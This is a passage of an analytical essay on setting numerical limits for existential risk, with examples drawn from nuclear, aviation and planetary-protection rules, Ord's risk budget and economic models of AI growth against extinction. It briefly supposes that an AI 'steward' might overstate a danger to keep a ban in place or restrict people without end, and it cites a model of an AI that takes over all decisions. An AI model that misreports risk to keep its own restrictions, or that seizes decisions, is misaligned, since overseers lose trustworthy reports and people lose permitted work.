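Russell used a different argument in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, also from December 2025. He reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His starting figure is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Reducing that benchmark by the same factors, 10 and 100, gives a limit on extinction risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

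The reductions are hard to justify. A meltdown may kill nobody outside the plant, while extinction would kill eight billion people, so extinction is far more than 100 times as bad by number of deaths. Russell's argument combines a very strict limit on meltdowns with a very small adjustment for extinction, and the two partly offset each other. His conclusion may still be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from nuclear regulation.

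Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow." Whitworth cites company heads' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, including 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, but doesn't say what period they cover. If 10% is treated as a yearly risk, it is 10 million times the limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Spreading it over a century lowers it a hundredfold to about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times the limit and within Russell's range.

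### Compton's limit for a single test

Scientists faced a similar question before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, when some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled a limit on this risk that people now usually quote as about 1 in 3 million. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, gave it as approximately three in a million, which is nine times higher. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been above that figure, but it was slightly below. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a very advanced AI before they build it. He named this probability the "Compton constant."

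Compton's limit applied to a single event, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly one. Taking a 1 in 3 million risk once adds as much risk as 33 years at Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, or 300 years if we use Buck's figure of 3 in a million. A steward would face the same problem when judging whether to allow the launch of a new technology. If it counted the whole risk in the launch year, it would forbid any launch with a risk above 1 in 100 million. But it could approve almost anything if it were free to choose how many years to spread the risk over, since even a 1% chance of extinction averages only 1 in 100 million a year over a million years. A yearly limit on transition risks therefore also needs to specify the period over which they are counted.

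### Carrying the limits over to extinction

No nuclear or aviation regulator has set a limit for the risk of human extinction. The conversions below are new calculations from the regulators' figures, and each keeps a different feature of the original rule.

One way to apply these limits to extinction is to keep each person's risk of death the same. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly chance of dying in it equals the yearly chance that it happens. The British level for broadly acceptable risk would then allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction a year, and the level at which risk becomes unacceptable would be 1 in 10,000. Among eight billion people, a 1 in a million chance would mean an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

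Another option is to keep the American ratio of 0.1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which would put the limit at about 1 in 87 million a year. Their other two bounds would put it at 1 in 14 million or 1 in 870 million. All three limits are calculated from upper bounds, so if the true natural rate is much lower, the limit should be lower too.

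A comparison with natural risks alone is also stricter than the NRC's own method. The accidents in the NRC's baseline include car crashes and falls, which people cause. The nearest equivalent for extinction would include the existential risk that humans already create. By Ord's estimates, that gives a limit of about 1 in 550,000 a year, roughly 160 times looser than 1 in 87 million. Strangely, a steward using this baseline would allow riskier activities as the world became more dangerous.

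A third method extends the British target for accidents with 100 or more deaths by requiring accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times less likely. At the limit for one site, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of 100 deaths amounts to an average of one death per thousand years. To keep that average for eight billion deaths, the chance of extinction must be below 1 in 8 trillion per year. If the number of deaths is raised to the power 1.2, as the American advisers proposed, the limit falls to about 1 in 300 trillion per year.

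| Original rule | What stays the same | Limit on extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 100 kinds of failure together | Risk per hour | 1 in 1,140 |
| British boundary of unacceptable risk | Each person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aviation, one kind of failure | Risk per hour | 1 in 114,000 |
| American 0.1% ratio, present existential risk | Share of other risks | 1 in 550,000 |
| British level of broadly acceptable risk | Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million |
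| American 0.1% ratio, natural extinction bound | Share of other risks | 1 in 87 million |
| British limit for 100 or more deaths | Average number of deaths | 1 in 8 trillion |
| The same limit, with deaths to the power 1.2 | Weighted number of deaths | 1 in 300 trillion |

The loosest and strictest limits differ by a factor of more than 200 billion. Even without the aviation figures and the 1.2 weighting, the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 8 trillion is a factor of 800 million. Russell's figure is close to the limit based on natural extinction, but someone who preferred a limit 100 times looser or 10,000 times stricter could also find a precedent. The steward can't derive the number from industrial practice, because that practice doesn't establish which feature of the old rule matters when everyone could die at once.

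That choice depends partly on one's ethical views. Keeping each person's risk constant makes most sense on a person-affecting view, where extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths and the loss of future generations doesn't matter. The limit of 1 in 8 trillion also leaves out future generations, so even though it is strict, it could be too loose on the impersonal view if everything else about the activity stayed the same.

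The straight-line method multiplies the deaths by 80 million but leaves the benefits unchanged. A power station provides electricity to a limited number of people, whereas a cure for cancer or a very capable AI could benefit the whole world. If a station at the British limit serves a million people, it causes an average of one death a year per billion people served. An activity that served all eight billion people and caused deaths at the same rate could have an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year, which is 8,000 times the straight-line limit. The figure of a million customers is invented, but some adjustment of this kind seems fair. The adjustment also turns the fixed limit into a comparison of risks and benefits.

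### What local limits leave out

The American objectives protect people who live within a mile or 10 miles of a plant. A new plant a thousand miles away adds almost nothing to their risk, so the NRC can use the same limit for every plant without knowing how many the country will build. This approach doesn't work for extinction, because an activity that could kill everyone adds to everybody's risk wherever it takes place, so many small risks add up.

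A steward would therefore need one total limit and a way to divide it among activities. The American advisers supported a modest version of this for a single plant, in which no single problem or type of accident should use up more than about 10% of any objective. For a steward with a total limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the same rule would allow each activity at most 1 in a billion. But ten activities could then use up the whole limit, and since the limit provides no way to choose among activities, a new medicine might have to wait because less useful projects had arrived first.

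The nuclear goals also leave out some of the harms that matter most here. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, although it still intended to keep them very low. If a steward made the same exception, its limit wouldn't cover a pandemic engineered by terrorists. And because the numerical objectives count only deaths, they wouldn't count humanity permanently losing control of its future if everyone stayed alive. The NRC's 1986 policy has a milder form of this problem, since it set no objective for contaminated land or damaged property.

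### Whether a limit should decide

These gaps make it hard to copy an industrial number, but a numerical limit could still be useful. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI make a case for setting limits on the risks from advanced AI. A limit on risk applies to the harm itself, whereas other rules apply to rough indicators of danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a system. The same standard can cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that safety spending goes where it does the most good. A limit also forces someone to act on risk estimates, and it lets developers choose the cheapest way to comply instead of locking in measures that may soon be out of date.

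Their strongest argument for giving a steward a fixed limit is that the limit would be set before the risk is estimated. A company that sees a risk estimate only after spending years on a product has an incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. If it has to name its limit first, it can't adjust the limit to suit the result. The makers of a steward could similarly use a published limit to notice when the steward starts forbidding things it would once have allowed.

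If the limit is fixed, the temptation is to adjust the risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low figures. A steward that made its own estimates could also overstate a danger to keep a ban in place. The three researchers' other objections are that the risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate, that AI has very many uses, both good and bad, and that any limit involves difficult moral choices. Someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. A steward that borrowed its limit from nuclear power would be adopting the nuclear industry's answers to these questions.

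Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions about AI without determining them. They mainly propose using a limit to set rules that are easier to check. Developers or regulators would first choose the limit and then map the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, for example by giving someone instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. From this they would work out how capable a system can become before the risk exceeds the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Tests of the system's abilities would then trigger the safeguards. Probability matters at each step, but Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, which can make the rules too restrictive. A steward that asked only what was possible would also be too restrictive, on a much larger scale,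 since almost any powerful technology could contribute to a catastrophe.

This resembles the NRC's practice of using its goals to judge its rules. In both cases, people decide what to do when an estimate is doubtful or a rule doesn't suit the case. An AI steward with the authority to block activities on its own would need similar judgement, or it would apply the limit more rigidly than nuclear regulators do.

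### Limits for AI by late 2026

No major AI law or leading AI company appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the yearly probability of extinction or another catastrophe by late 2026. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by a system's abilities or in other ways, and the companies that Koessler and colleagues examined that year had used abilities. The European Union's AI Act calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of a risk but gives no maximum probability. The Act gives developers extra duties when they use more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train a system, but this threshold identifies systems that need closer attention and doesn't set an acceptable level of danger.

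*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that there was still no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable AI systems. It listed deciding which risks to accept among the stages of risk management that have unsolved problems. Some researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, but most AI standards predate general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones.

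Lawmakers have found it easier to put a number on harm than on probability. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's system will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer and a regulator could agree that an accident would cause that much harm but disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of it was too high.

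## A risk budget for humanity's whole future

A fixed yearly limit caps the risk in each year, but the total risk still grows over time. Even at Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, humanity would face about a 10% chance of catastrophe over 10 million years and would almost certainly suffer one within a billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes capping the total instead, with a "strict risk budget over our entire future." He describes this budget as a non-renewable resource, since any risk one generation takes leaves less for later generations. A steward following this idea would estimate $R_1$, the cumulative risk if it allows an activity, over all future time and check whether it stays within the budget.

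### Existential security

The budget serves Ord's larger goal of existential security, in which risk is low and stays low. To reach it, people have to get through the dangers of the next few decades and build safeguards and institutions that protect everyone who comes later. Ord doesn't ask for zero risk, which he thinks is impossible and possibly counterproductive to pursue.

If humanity cut its existential risk from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 this century to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 10,000 years on average. That is only 5% of the time our species has existed.

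Now suppose the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

$$0.99 \times 0.991 \times 0.9919 \times \dots \approx 0.9046$$

Humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The first century is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the later decline in risk.

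### From a budget to a yearly limit

A simple rule connects the opening risk to the total. Let $r$ be the risk in the first period and $d$ the fraction by which it falls each period. The risks add up to

$$r + r(1-d) + r(1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{r}{d}$$

To see why, call the sum $S$. Multiplying every term by $1-d$ gives the same series without its first term, so $S - (1-d)S = r$ and $S = r/d$. In Ord's example, $r$ is 1% and $d$ is a tenth, so $S$ is 10%. The true total is slightly lower, at 9.54%, because humanity can only suffer one such catastrophe, and the sum counts later risks in full even if one has already happened. The rule therefore errs towards caution. The gap grows with the total. For example, a sum of 20% means a real risk of about 18%.

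The rule therefore limits the first period's risk to the budget multiplied by $d$. At Ord's rate of decline, a 10% budget allows 1% in the first century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. The table below compares three budgets with the present annual risk of 1 in 550 that Ord's estimates imply.

| Total budget | Opening annual limit, if risk falls by a tenth each century | Time until a constant 1 in 550 a year uses up the budget | How often that risk would have to halve to stay within the budget |
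|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 6 years | every 4 years |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 58 years | every 40 years |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 122 years | every 85 years |

The opening limit for a 10% budget is 10,000 times Russell's figure, but only about one-eighteenth of the present risk. If the risk were 1 in 6 this century, as Ord estimates, and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have only about a 17% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

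The annual limit depends as much on how fast risk falls as on the size of the budget. If risk halved every century, a 10% budget could allow a starting risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If it fell by only 1% a century, the starting limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year. A steward that expects risk to fall quickly will therefore allow more of it now. Whether risk will fall is disputed, and if the forecast is wrong, the steward will find out after it has used up the budget.

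Risk can keep falling forever and still exhaust any budget. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) plots the rate of catastrophe as a curve over time and calls the area under it $X$. The chance of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$, which is above zero only if the area is finite. If each century's risk were 1% divided by the century's number (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%, and so on), it would approach zero, but the sum would pass 10% after about 1.2 million years and keep growing without limit. If each century's risk were instead 1% divided by the square of its number, the sum would never exceed about 1.6%.

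The same condition means that a steward can't stay within a budget by freezing the world as it is, because the frozen world would keep its current level of risk and the area under the curve would grow forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

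If the future has an end, however, risk doesn't have to keep falling. The researcher Michael Aird points out that a constant risk can also keep the total risk small if it is extremely low. In his example, humanity faces a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year for a trillion years, which adds up to about 1%. Spreading a 10% budget evenly over a billion years would allow about 1 in 10 billion a year, one-millionth of the opening limit on Ord's declining path.

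Natural risk alone is far above that level. At Ord's estimate of roughly 1 in a million a year, it would use up a 10% budget in about 105,000 years, even if people did nothing dangerous. A steward with a budget for all time would therefore have to get defences built against asteroids and supervolcanoes and leave people free to develop them.

### A launch with a 4% risk

Budgets and yearly limits differ most for transition risks. Suppose a steward has a 10% budget and must decide about a technology whose launch carries a 4% chance of existential catastrophe. If the launch goes well, the technology halves all later state risk, perhaps by detecting and stopping new diseases before they spread.

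The steward would forbid the launch under a yearly limit. A 4% risk in one year is 400 times the opening limit of 1 in 10,000 and 4 million times Russell's figure. The extra safety comes in later years, so a yearly limit doesn't count it in the year of the launch.

With a budget, the steward counts the 4% once and adds the state risk that remains. Its decision then depends on how much state risk humanity would face over all time without the technology:

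| Later state risk without the technology | Total risk if the steward blocks the launch | Total risk if it allows the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 6.9% |
| 12% | 12% | 9.9% |
| 16% | 16% | 12.0% |

In the 12% case, the launch is the only way to stay within the budget. Even a steward that cared only about minimising total risk would allow it, since $R_1 - R_0$ is negative. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. Where risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero, and a society progressing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

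The other two cases are harder. At 16%, the steward exceeds its budget whatever it does, so it needs another rule for when no option fits, presumably to choose the one with the lowest total risk. At 6%, the launch makes humanity less safe but fits comfortably within the budget. The steward may allow it, but the budget doesn't determine whether the technology's other benefits justify an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk. By Bostrom's exchange rate for a billion-year future, those benefits would have to be worth at least 9 million years of delay.

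The timing also matters. If state risk fell at Ord's pace, the launch in the 12% case would take nearly a thousand years to prevent as much risk as it had added. The people alive at the launch would bear the danger, while most of the safety would go to their distant descendants. On a person-affecting view, the launch would therefore be a bad choice unless the technology also benefits people living now.

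The reduction in later state risk is also a forecast, and anyone who wants to launch has a reason to exaggerate it. If the technology cut that risk by a fifth instead of a half, total risk in the 12% case would be 13.3%, higher than if the steward had blocked the technology.

### How large the budget should be

Ord's proposal doesn't set the size of the budget. He uses a 90% chance of survival to illustrate how a falling risk adds up, not to recommend a 10% risk of catastrophe. The theory behind the budget doesn't set a size either. By Bostrom's calculation, a steward should keep reducing risk until another year's delay would do more harm than good, however much total risk remains.

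One could set the budget at the lowest risk people can realistically achieve. Space scientists did something like this when they worried that spacecraft might carry microbes to Mars and ruin the search for life there. According to a history published by NASA (2015), L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated in the early 1960s that the best sterilization methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to 1 in 10,000. Participants at a 1962 conference then adopted that figure as their goal.

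The lowest achievable total for existential risk depends heavily on whose estimates the steward believes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. On his estimate, a 10% budget meant to last forever would be gone in ten years. If Geoffrey Hinton is right that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing extinction, that risk alone would use up between half and all of a 20% budget. A steward with the authority to block AI development could refuse to accept this risk. But if the steward's makers treated AI development as unavoidable and raised the budget to make room for it, the budget would describe the danger without limiting it.

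### Dividing the total

The Mars scientists also tried a true budget. In 1966 a subcommittee of COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, recommended keeping the total chance that spacecraft would contaminate a planet of biological interest below 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000 of this, and all other nations together received 1.2 in 10,000. A NASA official divided the American share among missions according to their type and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly, while consultants kept a running account of the probability that past missions had contaminated their targets. The two Viking missions to Mars at first received 0.72 in 10,000 each. After earlier Mariner missions succeeded, NASA raised the Viking missions' combined share to 2 in 10,000.

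This worked in theory because the budget covered a short period and the claims on it could be counted. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) cites a 1967 study's projection of 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. A steward can't list the technologies that people will want in 10,000 years, so it has to reserve part of the budget for uses it can't foresee. The probability estimates were also unreliable. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the chance that Earth microbes would grow on Mars varied by a factor of up to 10 billion. In 1984 COSPAR stopped basing its policy mainly on probabilities and instead sorted missions into categories with set precautions.

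Work on AI risk from 2025 and 2026 uses parts of the same idea. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends that developers eventually state it as a product of probability and severity. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), no company it reviewed had done so. OpenAI, for instance, had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not made clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

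The closest recent design is *CENTRY* (2026), which gives a single AI system a total risk budget and divides it among the system's datasets, hardware and models. It continually updates its estimate of how much of the budget each part is using. A steward that did the same might learn from new evidence that a technology it approved decades ago had been far more dangerous than it thought. None of these proposals sets a budget for existential risk over humanity's whole future.

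A total does guard against a mistake that AI companies risk making now. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might weaken its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. If AI companies reasoned this way, each could call its own contribution small while the total kept rising. If each new model raised the existing risk by 5%, 15 models would double it. A steward with a budget would count the risk from all 15 models against the same total.

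### Overspending by early generations

Future people can't object when the present generation uses up their share of the risk budget. Ord's series suggests a partial remedy, which is to let each century use a tenth of whatever is left. With a budget of 10%, this rule produces his numbers. The first century gets 1% and leaves 9%, the second gets 0.9% and leaves 8.1%, and the budget never quite runs out. If the first century took 5%, the second would get only 0.5%, so the excess would reduce every later century's share instead of leaving one of them with nothing.

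The rule still favours people born early, because it gives half of the budget for all time to the first 660 years. Equal shares over a billion years would allow each century a risk of only 1 in 100 million, a limit nobody alive today could meet. Some favouritism seems unavoidable, since the first generations have the fewest defences, but it makes it harder to recognise when a generation is taking too much risk.

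It is also unclear whether surviving a risk should refill the budget. Suppose humanity survives the 4% launch. The survivors could claim the full 10% again because that launch can no longer hurt them, but they could say the same after every later launch. A civilization that refilled a 10% budget each time it used it up would have less than a 50% chance of surviving seven rounds.

To prevent this, the steward has to count past risks permanently. Strangely, this means that if two civilizations faced the same dangers and had equally good futures ahead, one could have to be much more cautious merely because its ancestors had been reckless. Bostrom's calculation includes only the risks and benefits still to come, which seems right. The better argument for counting past risks permanently is practical. Each generation will be tempted to excuse itself, and a steward that outlives them all could hold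 them to a commitment that elected governments would probably abandon.

### A ceiling or an allowance

Ord also writes that existential security is ultimately about reducing total risk "by as many percentage points as possible." This is hard to reconcile with a permitted amount of risk. If a steward with a 10% budget has brought the total down to 8%, the budget allows it to accept 2 more percentage points of risk, but by Ord's aim it should keep reducing the total.

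The two fit together if the budget is a ceiling that humanity must never plan to exceed and should stay as far below as it can. Ord probably means this, because he introduces the budget to warn against futures in which the accumulated risk climbs towards 100%. But a steward following that instruction would again never stop restricting people.

If the budget is an allowance, the steward can take on risk up to the full 10%. By Bostrom's figures, a steward that accepted the last 2 percentage points simply because the budget allowed it could lose the equivalent of 20 million years in exchange for minor conveniences.

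A steward could instead treat the budget as HSE treats the boundary of unacceptable risk. It would refuse any plan that exceeded the budget, and accept smaller risks only if they brought enough benefit. To judge that, it would need to know how much risk a cure or a higher income is worth, which a budget doesn't specify.

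## The view that risk should be weighed against higher living standards

Economists can estimate how much risk a higher income is worth because people already weigh small risks of death against money when they take a dangerous job for higher pay or decide whether to buy a smoke alarm. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones extended this reasoning to ask how large a risk of human extinction people should accept from an AI that makes them much richer.

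### The price of a year of life

American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 in goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*.

In his simplest model, an AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, and each year it also has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society decides when to switch it off, and the survivors keep the level of consumption they have reached for good. One more year of running the AI therefore adds *g* to each person's consumption in every later year. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing all those years, each worth *v* times consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as

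$$\delta v \le g, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \le \frac{g}{v}$$

With 10% growth and a *v* of 6, the cut-off is about 1.7% a year. Jones chose 10% to be generous to AI, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. At 2% growth, the cut-off falls to 0.33%, or 1 in 300 a year. That is nearly twice the present annual existential risk of 1 in 550 that Ord's estimates imply. Even if ordinary growth caused all of that risk, a steward using this rule would let growth continue for now.

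The rule is far looser than Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year. It would allow a risk of that size in exchange for a permanent rise in consumption of 6 parts in 100 million, or about a quarter of a cent a year for the average American.

The cut-off is so high partly because the AI is the only source of growth in this model. If consumption would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the AI adds only the other eight percentage points, and the cut-off for 10% growth falls to 1.3% at most.

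### Why the cut-off falls as people get richer

A second car adds less to most people's lives than the first one did, while dying costs them more the better their lives are. How quickly this happens depends on risk aversion, the number γ in the formula that Jones uses for the value of a year lived at consumption *c*:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ is exactly 1, log *c* replaces the fraction. Today's average American consumption counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. The constant *ū* makes a year of life worth six years of consumption at today's level. The ratio *v* is then

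$$v(c) = \bar{u}\,c^{\gamma-1} - \frac{1}{\gamma-1}$$

or $6 + \log c$ when γ is 1. If γ is 2, *ū* has to be 7, so *v* is $7c - 1$. It starts at 6 and reaches 13 once consumption has doubled. If γ is 1, it only reaches 6.7. Dividing 10% growth by *v* at different levels of consumption gives these yearly cut-offs:

| Consumption, compared with the US average today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
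| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| The same | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Double | 1.5% | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Ten times | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |

Society should switch the AI off when the falling cut-off meets the AI's actual risk. Jones worked out when this happens if the AI carries a 1% risk each year:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
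| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, society should never switch the AI on, because 2% is above today's cut-off of 1.7%. So a steward with a γ of 1 that revised its estimate from 1% to 2% would go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up," and nobody can currently estimate such risks to within a factor of two.

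Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles for it (see the top row of the first table). This is a problem for a steward because an extinction risk is the same for everyone, whereas regulators can set different standards for factories in rich and poor countries. A steward that used the American figure would hold back people who would gladly take the risk, and one that used a poor country's figure would impose the gamble on people with much less to gain. In the model, everyone's income also rises by the same percentage. If most of the extra income went to the owners of AI companies, everyone else would bear the same risk for a smaller reward.

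### What infinite wealth is worth

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, however much people consume. With a γ of 2, a year at today's American standard of living has a value of 6, and a year of infinite consumption has a value of 7, only a sixth more. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) explained the idea by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV.

Jones used this to study a singularity, which in his paper means that consumption becomes infinite. He changed the model so that humanity takes the whole extinction risk once, at the launch, and compared using the AI with never using it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. He also discounted the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumed that 1% of people die each year. Together these make each year count for 2% less than the one before. For a γ of 2, the total value of the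 future without the AI, and then with an AI that raises growth to 10%, is

$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.02} = 325, \qquad \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.10} \approx 341.7$$

The first term in each sum is the value of a future with infinite consumption, and the second is what people lose by not being infinitely rich yet. Since 325 is 95.1% of 341.7, the AI is worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. An immediate singularity removes the second term, which raises the total to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Going from 10% growth to infinite wealth therefore raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points.

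Jones's other cut-offs, calculated in the same way, are these:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction, because infinite consumption then has infinite value. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that many economists use a γ above 1.

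In the last two columns, the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do, so they raise the acceptable risk much more than money does. With a γ of 3, halving the death rate raises it by a factor of about 14, while a singularity without longer lives raises it by less than 50%.

### A stricter answer from the same method

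In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use similar mathematics but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They imagine an AI that takes over all important decisions. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. Otherwise, everyone dies at once. With a γ of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find that society should accept this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The cut-off is about 1 in 87,000 at a γ of 2, and 45% at a γ of 1.

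They also find that, in the same baseline case, an AI that was certain to cause extinction would be worth having only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the AI's danger kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, society should never build it.

Their result is stricter than Jones's mostly because they value life much more highly. They count death as no worse than living at the bare minimum needed to survive, and they don't fit their formula to what people pay for safety. Their published cut-offs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. If we keep their other assumptions but use Jones's figure, the cut-off rises from 0.28% to about 16%. At a γ of 2, it rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 8%.

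The higher value, 430 years of consumption for each year of life, doesn't fit how people live. By Jones's consumption figure, 430 years of consumption is about $17 million, so the life of a person with 40 years left would be worth about $690 million. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, which is HSE's rounded figure for British roads, would then be equivalent to losing $69,000 a year. That is more than the average American consumes, so almost nobody would use the roads.

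Growiec and Prettner have a better reason for caution, although their calculation doesn't directly include it. Someone who risks their own life can leave children behind, but extinction leaves nobody to have any. People may therefore accept more risk for themselves than humanity as a whole should accept. Jones's models treat the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower his cut-offs.

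### The objection to staking everything

Some people would also accept a risk of extinction for things other than money. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thinks it might be as high as 2%, which happens to be about the risk that Jones's model allows for 10% growth with a γ of 3.

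Aaronson wrote this post in March 2023 partly because readers had mistaken his Faust parameter for a forecast. He separately estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. But he thought the race was at least as likely to do so in saving humanity, in which case $R_1 - R_0$ could be zero or negative and a steward wouldn't need a Faust parameter to allow it. The parameter matters only when a technology makes humanity less safe overall. Even then, one person's willingness to take a 2% risk doesn't settle whether a steward may impose that risk, with an expected 160 million deaths, on eight billion others.

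A common objection to all these cut-offs is that nobody should ever bet everything they have. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling each bet and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything ten times in a row gives the highest average final wealth, about six times the starting money, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated bets, recommends betting only 20% of current wealth each time. It maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a gambler who follows it never risks losing everything.

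Humanity can't stake only 20% of itself on a dangerous launch, because extinction would kill everyone. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a steward has to forbid anything that raises the risk of it even slightly, so it would never stop restricting people.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about repeated gambles, since their risks add up. But when γ is above 1, Jones's reasoning limits the total risk. At a γ of 2, a year of life today has a value of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Each gamble the steward approves must raise the expected value of life, so after any number of them humanity's chance of survival must still be at least 6 in 7. The total risk from gambles whose only benefit is higher incomes therefore cannot exceed 1 in 7, or about 14%. At a γ of 3, the maximum is 1 in 13.

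This works somewhat like a risk budget, except that the steward doesn't have to keep track of how much risk earlier generations took. As people get richer, they have less left to gain, so the steward approves fewer gambles. But there is no limit if γ is 1, and the limit doesn't apply to technologies that also lengthen lives.

### Paying for safety

So far the steward has had two choices, to allow the AI or to block it. A third choice is to allow the AI but require people to spend money making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much would be worth spending.

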